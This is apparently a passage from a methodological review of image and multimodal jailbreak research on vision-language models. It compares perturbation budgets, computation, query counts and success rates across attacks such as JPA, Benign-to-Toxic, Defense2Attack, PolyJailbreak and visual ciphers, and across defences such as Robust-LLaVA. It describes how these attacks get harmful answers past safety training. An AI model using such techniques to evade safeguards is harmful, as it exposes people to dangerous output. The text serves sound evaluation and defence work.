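The two filters are equally effective judging by ASR alone, but the second makes the attack require about 4.5 times as much computation. One reason is that the attacker has to run the language model to check each candidate, whereas the frequency table only needs a lookup. A lookup adds very little to the FLOP count because it involves almost no arithmetic, but it still takes time and memory. The count also excludes building the table from a trillion tokens.

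Researchers disagree about whether the extra computation counts as protection. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that defenders should aim to make attacks take more resources than they are worth. Boreiko and colleagues say the filter that needs more computation gives a false sense of security, because the attack still works for anyone with enough computing power. The figures here support Boreiko and colleagues. A processor that sustains 10^14 FLOPs per second would finish in about 39 minutes instead of nine, which would hardly deter someone who wants one answer.

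### Reading a Pareto frontier

A Pareto frontier reduces a grid like the invented one to the options worth considering. To find it, the researcher fixes a target ASR, such as 50%, and lists every tested combination of attack, ε and computation that reaches it. They then remove every combination that another one dominates on distortion and computation.

Six combinations in the invented table reach 50%, and two remain after excluding any that another combination matches or beats on both ε and computation. These are B at 32/255 with 10^16 FLOPs and A at 16/255 with 10^18 FLOPs. A also reaches 50% at 32/255 with 10^17 FLOPs, but this combination is excluded because B needs only a tenth of that computation at the same ε.

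Neither remaining option is better than the other. An attacker who can use 32/255 should choose B. One limited to 16/255 needs A and 100 times as much computation. At 8/255, no tested amount of computation is enough for either attack. The frontier also depends on the target. At a target of 60%, it contains only A at 16/255.

The points shouldn't be joined with a sloping line, because nobody tested the combinations in between. A stepped line is safer because it assumes only that an attacker with a larger budget can still use an image made with a smaller one. B's surviving point scores exactly 50%, which is the target, so a few more failed requests could remove it, and A at 32/255 with 10^17 FLOPs would take its place. Resampling the requests and redrawing the frontier each time would show how often that happens.

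## How published image-perturbation jailbreaks compare budgets

Four papers on altered-image jailbreaks show how far researchers match budgets in practice. Qi and colleagues published an image attack in 2023, and the other three papers all use it. Xu and colleagues (2025) and Kim and colleagues (2025) each proposed a new attack and compared it with Qi's. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) used Qi's attack to test a defence. This section covers these four because the shared attack makes their settings easy to compare. They are not a systematic sample and can't show how common any practice is across the field.

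### What each paper held equal

In the table, JPA is the attack by Xu and colleagues, Benign-to-Toxic is the attack by Kim and colleagues, and Robust-LLaVA is the defence. VAP is another name for the original attack, and BAP is a later attack that changes both the image and the text.

| | Original attack (2023) | JPA (2025) | Benign-to-Toxic (2025) | Robust-LLaVA (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε in the main results | 16, 32, 64 and 255/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 128/255 |
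| Search steps | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 on LLaVA-1.5, 4,000 on InstructBLIP | Not in the main results |
| Starting image | Panda photograph, or noise at 255/255 | Panda photograph | Panda photograph | A harmless image, not specified |
| Answers per request | Ten for 40 requests, three for 1,225 toxicity prompts | Five | Not reported, but results average three runs | Not in the main results |
| Compared with | A text attack | VAP and BAP | The original attack | Three other image encoders |
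| Same ε for both sides | ε doesn't apply to text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same steps for both sides | Yes | No | On LLaVA-1.5 only | Not in the main results |
| Jailbreak results at several ε | Its image attack | JPA only | Benign-to-Toxic only | Not in the main results |
| Smallest perturbation that works | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not in the main results |
| Computation | Text attack used about 12 times as much | Seconds per step for JPA and VAP, hours of preparation | Type of processor only | Not in the main results |
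| Uncertainty | Spread over three repeats of the toxicity test | Not reported for ASR | Spread over three runs | Not in the main results |

The attack papers sample several answers to reduce the effect of chance and appear to average them, so extra attempts alone don't raise a method's score. The larger differences between budgets are in ε, the number of steps and preparation.

### The settings later papers inherited

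Qi and colleagues make one universal image for each model and budget, changing each colour value by up to 1/255 per step. They chose 5,000 steps because the loss had roughly levelled off by then, and eight example sentences per step because that filled the memory of one GPU.

Later papers kept many of these choices. Kim and colleagues use the same 66 derogatory sentences for the older attack, the same step size and at most 5,000 steps. Xu and colleagues use a panda photograph partly to match earlier attacks. Mia and Amini, who developed JaiLIP, also run their search for 5,000 rounds. But the budget varies from paper to paper. The original attack is a baseline at 255/255 in one of the 2025 papers, at 32/255 in another and at 128/255 in the test of Robust-LLaVA, so its scores in those papers are for attackers with three different budgets.

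The original results don't identify one best budget either. The table gives success rates on MiniGPT-4 for 40 handwritten requests, as judged by people. The category sizes in brackets are inferred from the percentages, and the last column uses them to combine the success rates across categories.

| Image | Identity attacks (13) | Disinformation (9) | Violence and crime (15) | Malice towards humanity (3) | All 40 |
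|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 39.8% |
| 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 67.0% |
| 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 77.8% |
| 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 78.8% |
| No limit | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 82.3% |

The image with no perturbation limit does best overall, 3.5 points ahead of the image limited to 64/255. But the limited searches start from the panda image, while the unlimited one starts from random noise, so the gap could come from the starting point as well as the budget. An unlimited search from the panda would separate the two effects.

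The toxicity test gives a different order. This table shows the share of answers with at least one kind of toxicity, according to Perspective API.

| Image | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| 16/255 | 53.6% | 61.3% | 30.3% |
| 32/255 | 59.4% | 60.2% | 52.3% |
| 64/255 | 67.2% | 59.9% | 51.5% |
| No limit | 66.0% | 55.7% | 50.6% |

The highest score comes at 64/255 on MiniGPT-4, 16/255 on InstructBLIP and 32/255 on LLaVA. Some of these peaks may be due to chance. On InstructBLIP, the standard deviations for the attacked images range from 3.3 to 4.9 points, so the scores from 16/255 to 64/255 are indistinguishable. The 22-point rise on LLaVA between 16/255 and 32/255 is much too large to be explained this way, although the result at each budget comes from only one search.

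Qi and colleagues also tried 1,000 prompts from an earlier collection meant to provoke harmful answers. On MiniGPT-4, OpenAI's moderation service flagged 17.5% of the answers as harassment at 32/255, compared with 14.4% at 64/255 and 15.6% with no limit. The best budget for this attack on this model is therefore 32/255, 64/255 or no limit, depending on the test. A researcher using the attack as a baseline can't find its strongest setting by copying one number from the original paper.

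A defence can also reverse the order, making the image with the larger budget the weaker attack. DiffPure adds noise to an incoming image and then uses an image generator to redraw it without the noise, which tends to remove the attack. At the strongest of three noise levels, it cut toxic answers from 66.0% to 31.0% for the unlimited image, but only from 53.6% to 48.1% for the image at 16/255. The image at 16/255 was also the stronger attack at the other two noise levels.

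### JPA against VAP and BAP

JPA starts from the observation that the same input may produce a harmful answer on one attempt and a refusal on the next. Xu and colleagues trained small networks to predict, from MiniGPT-4's internal activity, how often an input would draw a harmful answer. JPA alters the image to raise that predicted rate. A second version, MJPA, also has a language model rewrite the request.

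The researchers made every image on MiniGPT-4, then tested it on that model and four others, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attacks had very different perturbation budgets.

| Attack | Changes | ε | Steps | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAP | Image | 255/255 | 5,000 | 4.67 |
| JPA | Image | 16/255 | 1,000 | 3.05 |
| BAP | Image and text | 32/255 | 3,000 | Not reported |
| MJPA | Image and text | 16/255 | 1,000, plus three rewrites | Not reported |

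These are the success rates.

| Model | Unaltered | VAP | JPA | BAP | MJPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 51.5% | 63.4% | 79.9% | 71.1% | 87.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 19.7% | 32.1% | 39.6% | 50.7% | 52.1% |
| InternLM-VL | 16.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% | 39.0% | 66.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL | 31.0% | 35.1% | 36.9% | 32.9% | 52.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 3.9% | 4.4% | 6.5% | 10.8% | 15.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that JPA is "much more efficient than VAP" because it uses a smaller ε and fewer steps. On MiniGPT-4, the dominance rule supports this conclusion for the search itself, because JPA leads by 16.5 points with about a sixteenth of VAP's distortion limit and a fifth of its steps. At the reported speeds, JPA's search takes 51 minutes and VAP's takes about six and a half hours.

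JPA scored 72.6% at 4/255 and 76.1% at 8/255, so even at 4/255 it was nine points ahead of VAP with no perturbation limit. Most of JPA's gain over the unaltered image was already present at 4/255, but there are no measurements between zero and that budget.

#### Was VAP at its best?

The dominance rule assumes that the larger budget did not weaken VAP. Results from Qi and colleagues suggest that any loss of strength on MiniGPT-4 was small. In their toxicity test, the unlimited image was only 1.2 points behind the best limited one, and on the 40 requests it came first. The attack did worse at 16/255 than with no limit in both tests. A matched run at 16/255 would therefore probably have widened JPA's lead on this model.

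Some doubt remains because one search can end at a poor image, and the search wasn't repeated. VAP raised success by only 11.9 points over the unaltered image here, compared with 42.5 points on the 40 original requests. Different requests and a different judge could explain the smaller gain, which also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that such images work poorly on requests that aren't openly toxic. An unlucky search could also explain it.

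On the other four models, the unlimited budget may well have hurt VAP's results. When Qi and colleagues transferred images from MiniGPT-4 to InstructBLIP, the image with an unlimited budget produced toxic answers to 50.7% of prompts, and the image with a budget of 16/255 did so for 57.5%. That 6.8-point difference is nearly as large as JPA's 7.5-point lead over VAP on InstructBLIP. The two tests measure different things, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but a VAP image at 16/255 might have closed much of the gap.

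JPA's leads on DeepSeek-VL and Qwen-VL are only about two points. Xu and colleagues estimated the success rate of one input ten times, using five answers each time, and got results from 0% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. If 100 requests were all this variable, variation in the answers alone would give their average success rate a standard deviation of about two points, so those two leads are weak evidence. The 15-point lead on InternLM-VL is harder to dismiss.

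#### Preparation time

JPA's 51 minutes don't include training its predictor. Generating 20 answers to each training request took about four hours on eight graphics processors, or 32 processor-hours. If each image search ran on one similar processor, JPA used about 33 processor-hours in total and VAP used 6.5. With 33 processor-hours, a researcher could run VAP's search five times and keep the image that did best on a separate set of requests.

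An attacker who makes many images for MiniGPT-4 can reuse the predictor. This saves about 5.6 hours per image, so JPA takes less total time from the sixth image onward. But the attack makes universal images, so the attacker may need only one.

A test with fewer training answers allows a closer comparison. The processor-hours below are based on the assumption that generation time is proportional to the number of answers.

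| Answers per training request | Estimated preparation (processor-hours) | JPA's success on MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 71.0% |
| 20 | 32 | 79.9% |
| 40 | 64 | 81.1% |

With five answers, JPA's preparation and search together take about nine processor-hours, compared with 6.5 for VAP, and JPA still leads by 7.6 points. The claim of efficiency looks reasonable, but JPA's advantage in computation is far smaller than its advantage in step count. For a single image, JPA uses more computation than VAP even with only five answers. These totals exclude training the predictor and labelling the answers with GPT-4.

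JPA also had better information about the test than VAP did. Its training requests came from the same three collections as the test requests, and GPT-4 judged both its training answers and its final ones. VAP's search used 66 derogatory sentences and no verdicts from the judge. If GPT-4 tends to count some kind of harmless answer as a successful jailbreak, JPA could learn to produce that kind of answer. Scoring the final answers with a second judge would show how much of JPA's lead depends on this.

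#### Attacks that also change the text

JPA beats BAP on MiniGPT-4 and DeepSeek-VL, although it uses a smaller ε, runs for fewer steps and does not change the text. BAP does better on the other three models but also uses a larger budget there, so neither attack dominates.

MJPA beats BAP on all five models, by 1.3 points on InstructBLIP to 27.5 points on InternLM-VL. On InternLM-VL, rewriting the text raises the success rate from JPA's 33.7% to 66.5%, but it's unclear how much the image contributes because the paper reports no result for the rewritten text with an unaltered image. The computation is also uncertain, because the paper identifies the rewriting model as Qwen-VL-Plus in one passage and Qwen2.5-7B in another.

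Xu and colleagues also ran JPA on an image that VAP had already altered, which raised success on MiniGPT-4 from 63.4% to 90.5%. JPA's limit of 16/255 is measured from the VAP image, which may look nothing like an ordinary photograph. The two methods can therefore work together, but the 90.5% isn't comparable with the 79.9% that JPA reached starting from the panda image.

### Sweeping one method or all of them

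Kim and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of two attacks. On LLaVA-1.5, the older attack and Benign-to-Toxic both have a perturbation limit of 32/255 and take 5,000 steps of size 1/255. Each Benign-to-Toxic step uses only one of the attack's two kinds of training example, so the two attacks should also need similar computation.

The match is weaker on InstructBLIP, where Kim and colleagues stopped their own search at 4,000 steps after comparing its results on AdvBench and HarmBench, two sets of requests that also appear in the main results. On AdvBench, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge, stopping at 4,000 steps instead of 5,000 gained 4.2 points, most of the new attack's 5.7-point lead. Kim and colleagues report no such choice for the older attack. With GPT-4o as the judge, the lead is 28 points, far too large for the choice of steps to explain.

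AdvBench and HarmBench were also used to choose the mix of training examples, so the other request sets give a cleaner test. Llama Guard 3 judged these answers.

| Requests | InstructBLIP, older attack | InstructBLIP, Benign-to-Toxic | LLaVA-1.5, older attack | LLaVA-1.5, Benign-to-Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 70.3% | 80.0% | 41.7% | 66.7% |
| StrongREJECT | 83.0% | 87.2% | 30.1% | 73.6% |

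The lead on LLaVA-1.5 is large on both sets. At 32/255, Benign-to-Toxic is very probably the better attack on that model.

Both of the 2025 attack papers vary ε only for the new method. This shows how the new attack behaves at small budgets, but not at what budget one attack overtakes the other. It can still show that the new attack wins with a smaller budget, as when JPA at 4/255 beats VAP with no limit. Mia and Amini instead run the older attack at three budgets and their own, JaiLIP, at one setting. This shows whether the older attack improves with ε, but not what JaiLIP would achieve with less distortion.

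Kim and colleagues tested both attacks after saving the images as JPEG files, a common format that discards fine detail. Even at a quality setting of 95 out of 100, the older attack's success rate against LLaVA-1.5 on AdvBench fell from 25.5% to 16.7%, no better than the 16.9% for an unaltered image. Benign-to-Toxic fell from 58.6% to 39.7%, which reduced its lead from 33 points to 23. An attack's stated ε may therefore overstate how much of the perturbation reaches a model that receives compressed uploads.

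### Defence tests at large budgets

Research on defences instead holds the attack fixed and changes the model. Malik and colleagues replaced the image encoder in LLaVA with encoders that other researchers had trained on attacked images. That training limited the change to each pixel to 4/255, but the jailbreak test allowed 128/255 to check the models against a strong attack. At 128/255, a mid-grey pixel can become black or white, so the starting picture restricts the attack very little.

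The test paired the attack image with 1,200 prompts meant to elicit toxic text. CLIP is LLaVA's usual encoder. FARE and Sim-CLIP are versions of CLIP that other researchers had hardened. Robust-LLaVA comes in two sizes, H and the larger G.

| Encoder | Toxic answers | Share of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 503 | 41.9% |
| Sim-CLIP | 422 | 35.2% |
| FARE | 299 | 24.9% |
| Robust-LLaVA H | 272 | 22.7% |
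| Robust-LLaVA G | 137 | 11.4% |

The attack used the same ε on every encoder, and G produced about a quarter as many toxic answers as CLIP. The table has no row for an unaltered image, though, and these prompts can produce toxic text without any attack. Kim and colleagues used the same classifier and prompts from the same collection, and in their main results LLaVA-1.5 gave toxic answers to 43.2% of prompts with an unaltered image. That is slightly more than the 41.9% for CLIP under attack. They used a larger version of the model and a different instruction, so this doesn't show that the attack failed, but some of the difference between encoders could exist before anyone alters the image. Results at ε = 0 would show whether it does.

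The same paper tests attacks on ordinary image tasks at several budgets, and the results show why this is useful. In one test, the attacker tried to make the model output a chosen sentence. The success rate was 0% on FARE, Sim-CLIP and G at both 2/255 and 4/255, so the three would have ranked as equal if testing had stopped there. At 8/255, the attack succeeded 12% of the time on FARE, 2.7% on Sim-CLIP and 0% on G.

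In the same sweep, on questions about text in pictures, H scored higher than G at 4/255 (15.9% vs. 14.5%) but lower at 8/255 (8.2% vs. 10.2%). Each figure comes from 500 images, so chance could explain the change, but the sweep at least shows that the order is uncertain.

*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) continues the work on Robust-LLaVA and reports that its models substantially reduce toxic output at every attack strength tested. A reduction at every budget is stronger evidence for a defence than the same reduction at 128/255 alone, because a hardened encoder could plausibly help against small changes and fail against large ones, or the reverse.

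The 2026 study also tests a defence that randomly changes the image just before the model processes it. On ordinary image tasks under attack, this raised an undefended model's performance from near zero to a level comparable with the hardened models. The attacker in this test has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know about the random changes. An attacker who knew about them could search for an image that survives them. The hardened encoders were tested against an attacker with full access, which is a harder test.

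### Budgets in transfer attacks

Transfer attacks are usually weaker on the new model, and the most detailed results in these papers don't support raising ε as a general way to compensate. Those results come from Qi and colleagues, who tested all six pairings of their three models at four budgets. The table gives the share of toxic answers on the target model.

| Prepared on → used on | Unaltered image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
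|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 55.1% | 56.5% | 50.7% |
| LLaVA → InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 33.7% | 34.3% | 35.5% | 46.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 → LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| InstructBLIP → LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 8.8% | 10.1% | 6.6% |
| InstructBLIP → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 49.5% | 52.4% | 41.2% |
| LLaVA → MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7% | 30.8% | 31.5% |

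In four of the six pairs, the smallest budget gives the highest score, and the unlimited image is best in only one. Seven of the 24 attack results are below the result for an unaltered image, though some by a tiny amount. Larger budgets may score lower because they let the search exploit peculiarities of the model it runs on, or the drops may be due to chance, since there is only one image for each model and budget. The unlimited images also started from noise, but that can't explain the drops between 16/255 and 32/255, because both of those searches started from the panda.

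The summary table in the original paper gives only the most effective of the four budgets for each pair, and at that budget every pair shows an increase in toxicity. An attacker could find the most effective budget by trying four images on the target, but those trials use target calls. A rival method that gets only one image and one budget is therefore at a disadvantage. A fairer procedure would choose ε on a third model and then test the chosen image once on the target.

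Kim and colleagues transferred both of their attacks at 32/255, the same limit they used elsewhere. Against LLaVA, Benign-to-Toxic led the older attack by 0 to 4 points across three request sets and two source models. Its lead was larger against MiniGPT-4, at 2 to 13 points for images made on InstructBLIP. The transfer table has no results for unaltered images, so it shows which attack did better but not how much either one improved on an unaltered image.

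The unequal budgets in the comparison between JPA and VAP matter most for transfer to other models. There is fair evidence that VAP did better on MiniGPT-4 itself without a perturbation limit, but both sets of images that Qi and colleagues transferred from MiniGPT-4 to other models did worst without one.

### Which standards the papers meet

The three attack papers each state ε, the number of steps and the starting image for their own attack, and include results for an unaltered image in their main comparisons. None relies on best-of-K success. A reader can usually work out what the new attack was allowed to do.

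Papers are less consistent about giving rival methods equal budgets. Kim and colleagues match ε and nearly match the number of steps, while Xu and colleagues match neither. Researchers sometimes report the spread between runs. They also sometimes vary ε, but in the 2025 attack papers they do so only for the method they propose. The details they give about computation range from the name of a processor to the number of seconds per step.

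None of the attack papers plots two image jailbreaks over the same range of ε, looks for the smallest perturbation that works, or gives both attacks a stated and equal amount of tuning. None reports total computation, including preparation. None repeats the search and reports results separately for each image, which matters because each attack depends on a single universal image.

The simplest of these gaps would take little work to fill. At the speed Xu and colleagues report, running VAP at JPA's settings of 16/255 and 1,000 steps would take about 78 minutes. Running VAP for its usual 5,000 steps at each of the three budgets they tested for JPA (4/255, 8/255 and 16/255) would take less than 20 hours in total.

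## Comparing multimodal attacks that have no single pixel limit

Some jailbreaks don't start from an original image, and others also change the text or use sound. For these attacks, the perturbation budget (ε) either is undefined or covers only part of what the attacker did.

### What ε leaves out

FigStep (2023) writes the harmful request on a plain background so that the model reads it from the image. The image's distance from a blank white page means very little. A single black full stop has an L∞ distance of 255/255, the same as a full page of text, and L2 and L0 grow with the size of the lettering even though the request stays the same.

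Other attacks convey the request through a scene. One attack in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* replaces a dangerous object with a banana and relies on the surroundings to imply what was there. The original and edited pictures can be compared, but the attacker made both and the model sees only the edited one. The distance between them mostly reflects how much of the picture the banana covers.

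When an attack alters both an image and text, ε limits only the pixel changes. An attack that changes pixels by up to 8/255 and adds 20 tokens of text has the same ε as one that makes only the same pixel changes. Tokens have no general conversion rate to pixel changes, so the two limits have to stay separate.

### Defense2Attack and its baselines

In *Defense-to-Attack*, Zhao, Zheng and Ma (2025) compared their attack, Defense2Attack, with several other kinds, including two image attacks, imgJP and Qi and colleagues' VAA. Defense2Attack alters the image by up to 32/255 over 5,000 steps, has GPT-4o rewrite the request, and adds ten tokens written by a small trained model.

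| Requests | Attack | Changes | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 by Qi and colleagues | VAA | Image | 57.5% | 47.5% | 42.5% |
| 40 by Qi and colleagues | Defense2Attack | Both | 77.5% | 22.5% | 65.0% |
| 100 from AdvBench | imgJP | Image | 75% | 66% | 45% |
| 100 from AdvBench | GCG | Text | 60% | 46% | 58% |
| 100 from AdvBench | AutoDAN | Text | 80% | 59% | 60% |
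| 100 from AdvBench | Defense2Attack | Both | 81% | 74% | 73% |
| MM-SafetyBench | BAP | Both | 61.0% | 62.3% | 58.5% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Defense2Attack | Both | 82.1% | 79.9% | 77.2% |

These results can't support a single ranking. VAA and BAP were tested on different requests, so their scores don't show which is stronger. The attacks in the AdvBench rows were tested on the same requests, but ε doesn't apply to GCG or AutoDAN, and Zhao and colleagues give an ε only for their own attack. If imgJP had a tighter limit, its scores would reflect both that limit and its method.

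Defense2Attack's score of 22.5% on MiniGPT-4 may also be a misprint. Zhao and colleagues write that Defense2Attack beats VAA on every model, by 20% on average, but this score is 25 points below VAA's. A score of about 65% would fit the stated average.

Defense2Attack outperformed BAP with one attempt per request, while BAP had up to five, but these counts exclude the target calls used to train Defense2Attack. The model that writes its ten extra tokens was trained using the target's answers, typically over about 200 passes through the training prompts. Each pass draws one answer per prompt, so that makes about 200 target calls for each training prompt.

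Those prompts covered all 13 topics in MM-SafetyBench, where Defense2Attack leads BAP by 18 to 21 points. On RedTeam-2K, which the training didn't use, the lead is only 0.2 to 2.4 points. Part of the larger lead may therefore come from training on similar requests. But BAP also scores about 80% on RedTeam-2K, which leaves less room for improvement.

A clearer layout would put image attacks in one table with a shared ε, text attacks in a second with a shared limit on length or fluency, and joint attacks in a third with both limits. The three groups share only two budgets, attempts and computation, so a table that combines the groups should give every attack the same amount of both and describe each attack's other limits.

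### The two-by-two design

When a joint attack changes both the text and the image, one of the two changes may account for nearly all of its success. Researchers can check this with a two-by-two design, which tests the model with neither change, only the text change, only the image change, and both.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *JailBound* on three models, with an image limit of 8/255 and a 20-token suffix. They tested two ways of changing both the image and the suffix. In one, they searched for each separately and then combined them. In the other, their proposed attack, they changed both in a single search.

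| Change | Llama-3.2-11B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 73.1% | 30.7% | 57.7% |
| Text only | 80.4% | 66.2% | 82.1% |
| Image only | 82.0% | 54.8% | 74.0% |
| Both, separate searches | 88.3% | 80.4% | 91.4% |
| Both, joint search | 94.4% | 91.4% | 97.2% |

The first row is high partly because the requests come from MM-SafetyBench, which pairs each one with a picture of unsafe content. "Neither" therefore means no further changes, and the limit of 8/255 applies to a picture that already helps convey the request.

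On Qwen2.5-VL, the suffix adds 35.5 points with the original picture but only 25.6 with the altered one. The two changes may seem to interfere with each other, but a second change also has fewer unbroken requests left to work on. Comparing failures allows for this. With neither change, 69.3% of requests fail. The suffix cuts failures to 0.49 of that level and the image cuts them to 0.65. If the two effects were independent, the failure rate with both would be:

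69.3% × 0.49 × 0.65 = 22%

That gives an expected ASR of 78%, close to the measured 80.4%. The same calculation gives 87% for Llama and 89% for MiniGPT-4, again slightly below the measured rates. So the separately made image and suffix work about as well together as two unrelated attacks would. The joint search raises ASR by another 6 to 11 points.

The overall rates don't show that adding an image to the suffix sometimes gave no benefit. For fraud requests, the suffix alone succeeded on 89.8% with Qwen2.5-VL, the same rate as both combined attacks. For privacy requests, adding the separately made image lowered the rate from 92.8% to 87.6%.

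*PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger interaction. Its attack needs no access to the target's weights. Other models rewrite the request and create a picture, and the attack then revises both for up to 15 steps.

| Change | Average of eight models | LLaMA-3.2-Vision | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 8.9% | 18.1% | 2.0% |
| Text only | 58.6% | 53.4% | 25.5% |
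| Image only | 21.1% | 3.0% | 25.0% |
| Both | 83.3% | 75.9% | 97.3% |

If the effects were independent, the success rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash would be about 43%, less than half the measured rate. On LLaMA-3.2-Vision, the pictures lower the success rate of the original requests but raise that of the rewritten ones by more than 22 points. A researcher who tested the image-only condition alone would have concluded that the pictures were useless.

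The comparison also depends on how the researchers made each half of the attack. Wang and colleagues describe the text-only condition as prompts generated by PolyJailbreak. These could have come from a new search for text alone or from the text half of a joint attack. In the second case, some prompts may refer to a picture that the model can't see. The test would then underestimate text attacks, much as filtering finished prompts underestimated PRS.

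### The missing control

The two-by-two design shows what each half of the attack adds, but it doesn't make the budgets equal. It also needs a single-channel control that gets the same total computation and number of attempts as the joint attack. Suppose a text attack scores 50%, an image attack scores 45%, and the two together score 65% after twice as much computation. If the text attack reaches 62% with the same doubled computation, adding the image raises the score only three points more than extra searching does.

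The control can use the extra computation for a longer search or several searches from different starting points. If the joint attack gets only one answer from the target, the control should submit only its best result, as measured by the loss.

Song and colleagues report that their search takes 100 to 150 rounds, but they don't break down the computation by condition. In the joint search, one loss gives the gradients for both the image and the suffix, so each round should take little more computation than a round for the image alone. If every search ran for the same number of rounds, the two separate searches together needed about twice as many rounds as the joint search, which beat them with roughly half the computation. Controlling for computation matters more when comparing the separate version with the image or suffix search alone, because it used about twice the computation of either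 one.

A further test could raise ε for the image-only attack until it matched the joint attack. The increase in ε would show how much added distortion has the same effect as the 20-token suffix on that model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that they used fixed budgets and that a finer analysis of perturbation size would be useful.

*Align is not Enough* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a joint attack with the text attack GCG and the image attack by Qi and colleagues, all without a pixel limit. The success rates in the table are based on GPT-4's judgments.

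| | Joint attack | GCG | Image attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image steps | 2,500 | – | 5,000 |
| Suffix steps | 1,000 | 500 | – |
| Candidates per suffix step | 128 | 512 | – |
| Suffix length | 10 tokens | 20 tokens | – |
| ASR on LLaVA-7B | 80% | 75% | 46% |
| ASR on MiniGPT-v2-7B | 85% | 77% | 66% |

The image attack takes twice as many image steps as the joint attack, but it calculates only one gradient per step, while the joint attack also calculates gradients at five nearby points. If a gradient takes as much computation as two forward passes, and every pass covers the same number of requests, the totals are about 170,000 forward passes for the joint attack, 257,000 for GCG and 10,000 for the image attack. A lack of computation therefore probably doesn't explain why GCG did worse than the joint attack. The image attack used less than a tenth of the joint attack's computation, which could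 explain part of its 19- to 34-point deficit.

### Pictures and their text versions

When an attack hides a request in a picture, it could succeed because the request is hidden or because the model receives it as an image. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* separates these effects by pairing each visual attack with a text version. The visual cipher presents the request as a row of symbols, with a key in a second image. The text cipher uses made-up words and a written key instead, but keeps the same instructions and number of decoy entries.

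The table gives success rates for one attempt and for the best of five. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and only a full, useful answer counted as a success.

| Model | Text cipher | Visual cipher | Text replacement | Object replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.4% / 10.7% | 15.1% / 40.9% | 6.1% / 8.1% | 0.7% / 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.8% / 89.3% | 90.6% / 97.5% | 55.4% / 58.8% | 34.5% / 52.0% |
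| GPT-5.2 | 1.9% / 5.7% | 3.8% / 8.2% | 12.8% / 16.9% | 6.8% / 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% / 86.8% | 62.9% / 86.2% | 25.3% / 29.5% | 30.1% / 35.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 58.5% / 84.9% | 62.3% / 87.4% | 35.6% / 39.0% | 28.1% / 41.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% / 15.1% | 8.2% / 14.5% | 18.4% / 19.0% | 31.0% / 45.6% |

On Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture accounts for most of the visual cipher's success, since the text version has a success rate of only 10.7% in five attempts. On the two Qwen models, the cipher works about as well in text, so the encoding explains the high scores. A comparison with the plain request alone would not have shown this difference.

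The control doesn't fully isolate safety training, because an attack can fail when the model misreads the symbols as well as when it refuses. The researchers found high rates of misunderstanding and suggest that such attacks may get stronger as models get better at reading images. Their judges score refusals and misunderstandings separately, so reporting both rates for each version would show which kind of failure explains a gap.

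The number of attempts can also change which version performs better. On Qwen3-VL-32B, text replacement leads object replacement by 7.5 points after one attempt but trails by 2.1 after five. The researchers describe object replacement as equal or stronger on this model, which is true only for five attempts.

Their fourth attack turns hidden words into picture riddles, and its success rates are the same in the one-attempt and five-attempt columns. They counted a request as broken if any combination of riddles worked. With three riddles for each of up to four words, a request could have up to 81 combinations, so neither rate is comparable to the cipher's.

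The study also tests five older attacks. One of them, FigStep, has a success rate of 33.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5 with one attempt and 45.9% with five, higher than the visual cipher in both cases. But the attacks were apparently not all tested on the same number of requests. The cipher results fit a set of 159, while nearly all the results for HADES, another older attack, are whole percentages, as they would be for a set of 100. Small gaps between the cipher and HADES results could therefore come from the choice of requests.

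### Query averages that stop at success

*A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes HACA, an attack that combines six text and image strategies for each request. The paper limits HACA and the three rival attacks that query the target repeatedly, including Ideator and HADES, to ten queries. On InternVL-3.5, HACA succeeded on 99.14% of 350 requests with an average of 1.72 queries, compared with 81.43% and 3.15 for Ideator.

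Average query counts for successful attacks are hard to interpret without a common query limit. Suppose an attack succeeds on half its requests at the first query and on the other half at the fiftieth. With a limit of ten queries, it succeeds on 50% of requests, and its successes take one query on average. With a limit of 100, it succeeds on all of them, but takes 25.5 queries on average. The same attack looks much less efficient under the higher limit because the average now includes the harder requests.

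Even with a common limit, query averages have to include failures, just as FLOP averages do. On GPT-5, Ideator failed on 35.43% of requests. If each failure counted as ten queries and each success as at least one, its average would be at least 4.19, but the reported average is 3.82. The last column below assumes that all the reported averages cover only successes, and adds ten queries for each failure.

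| Model and attack | ASR | Reported average | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-3.5, HACA | 99.14% | 1.72 | 1.79 |
| InternVL-3.5, Ideator | 81.43% | 3.15 | 4.42 |
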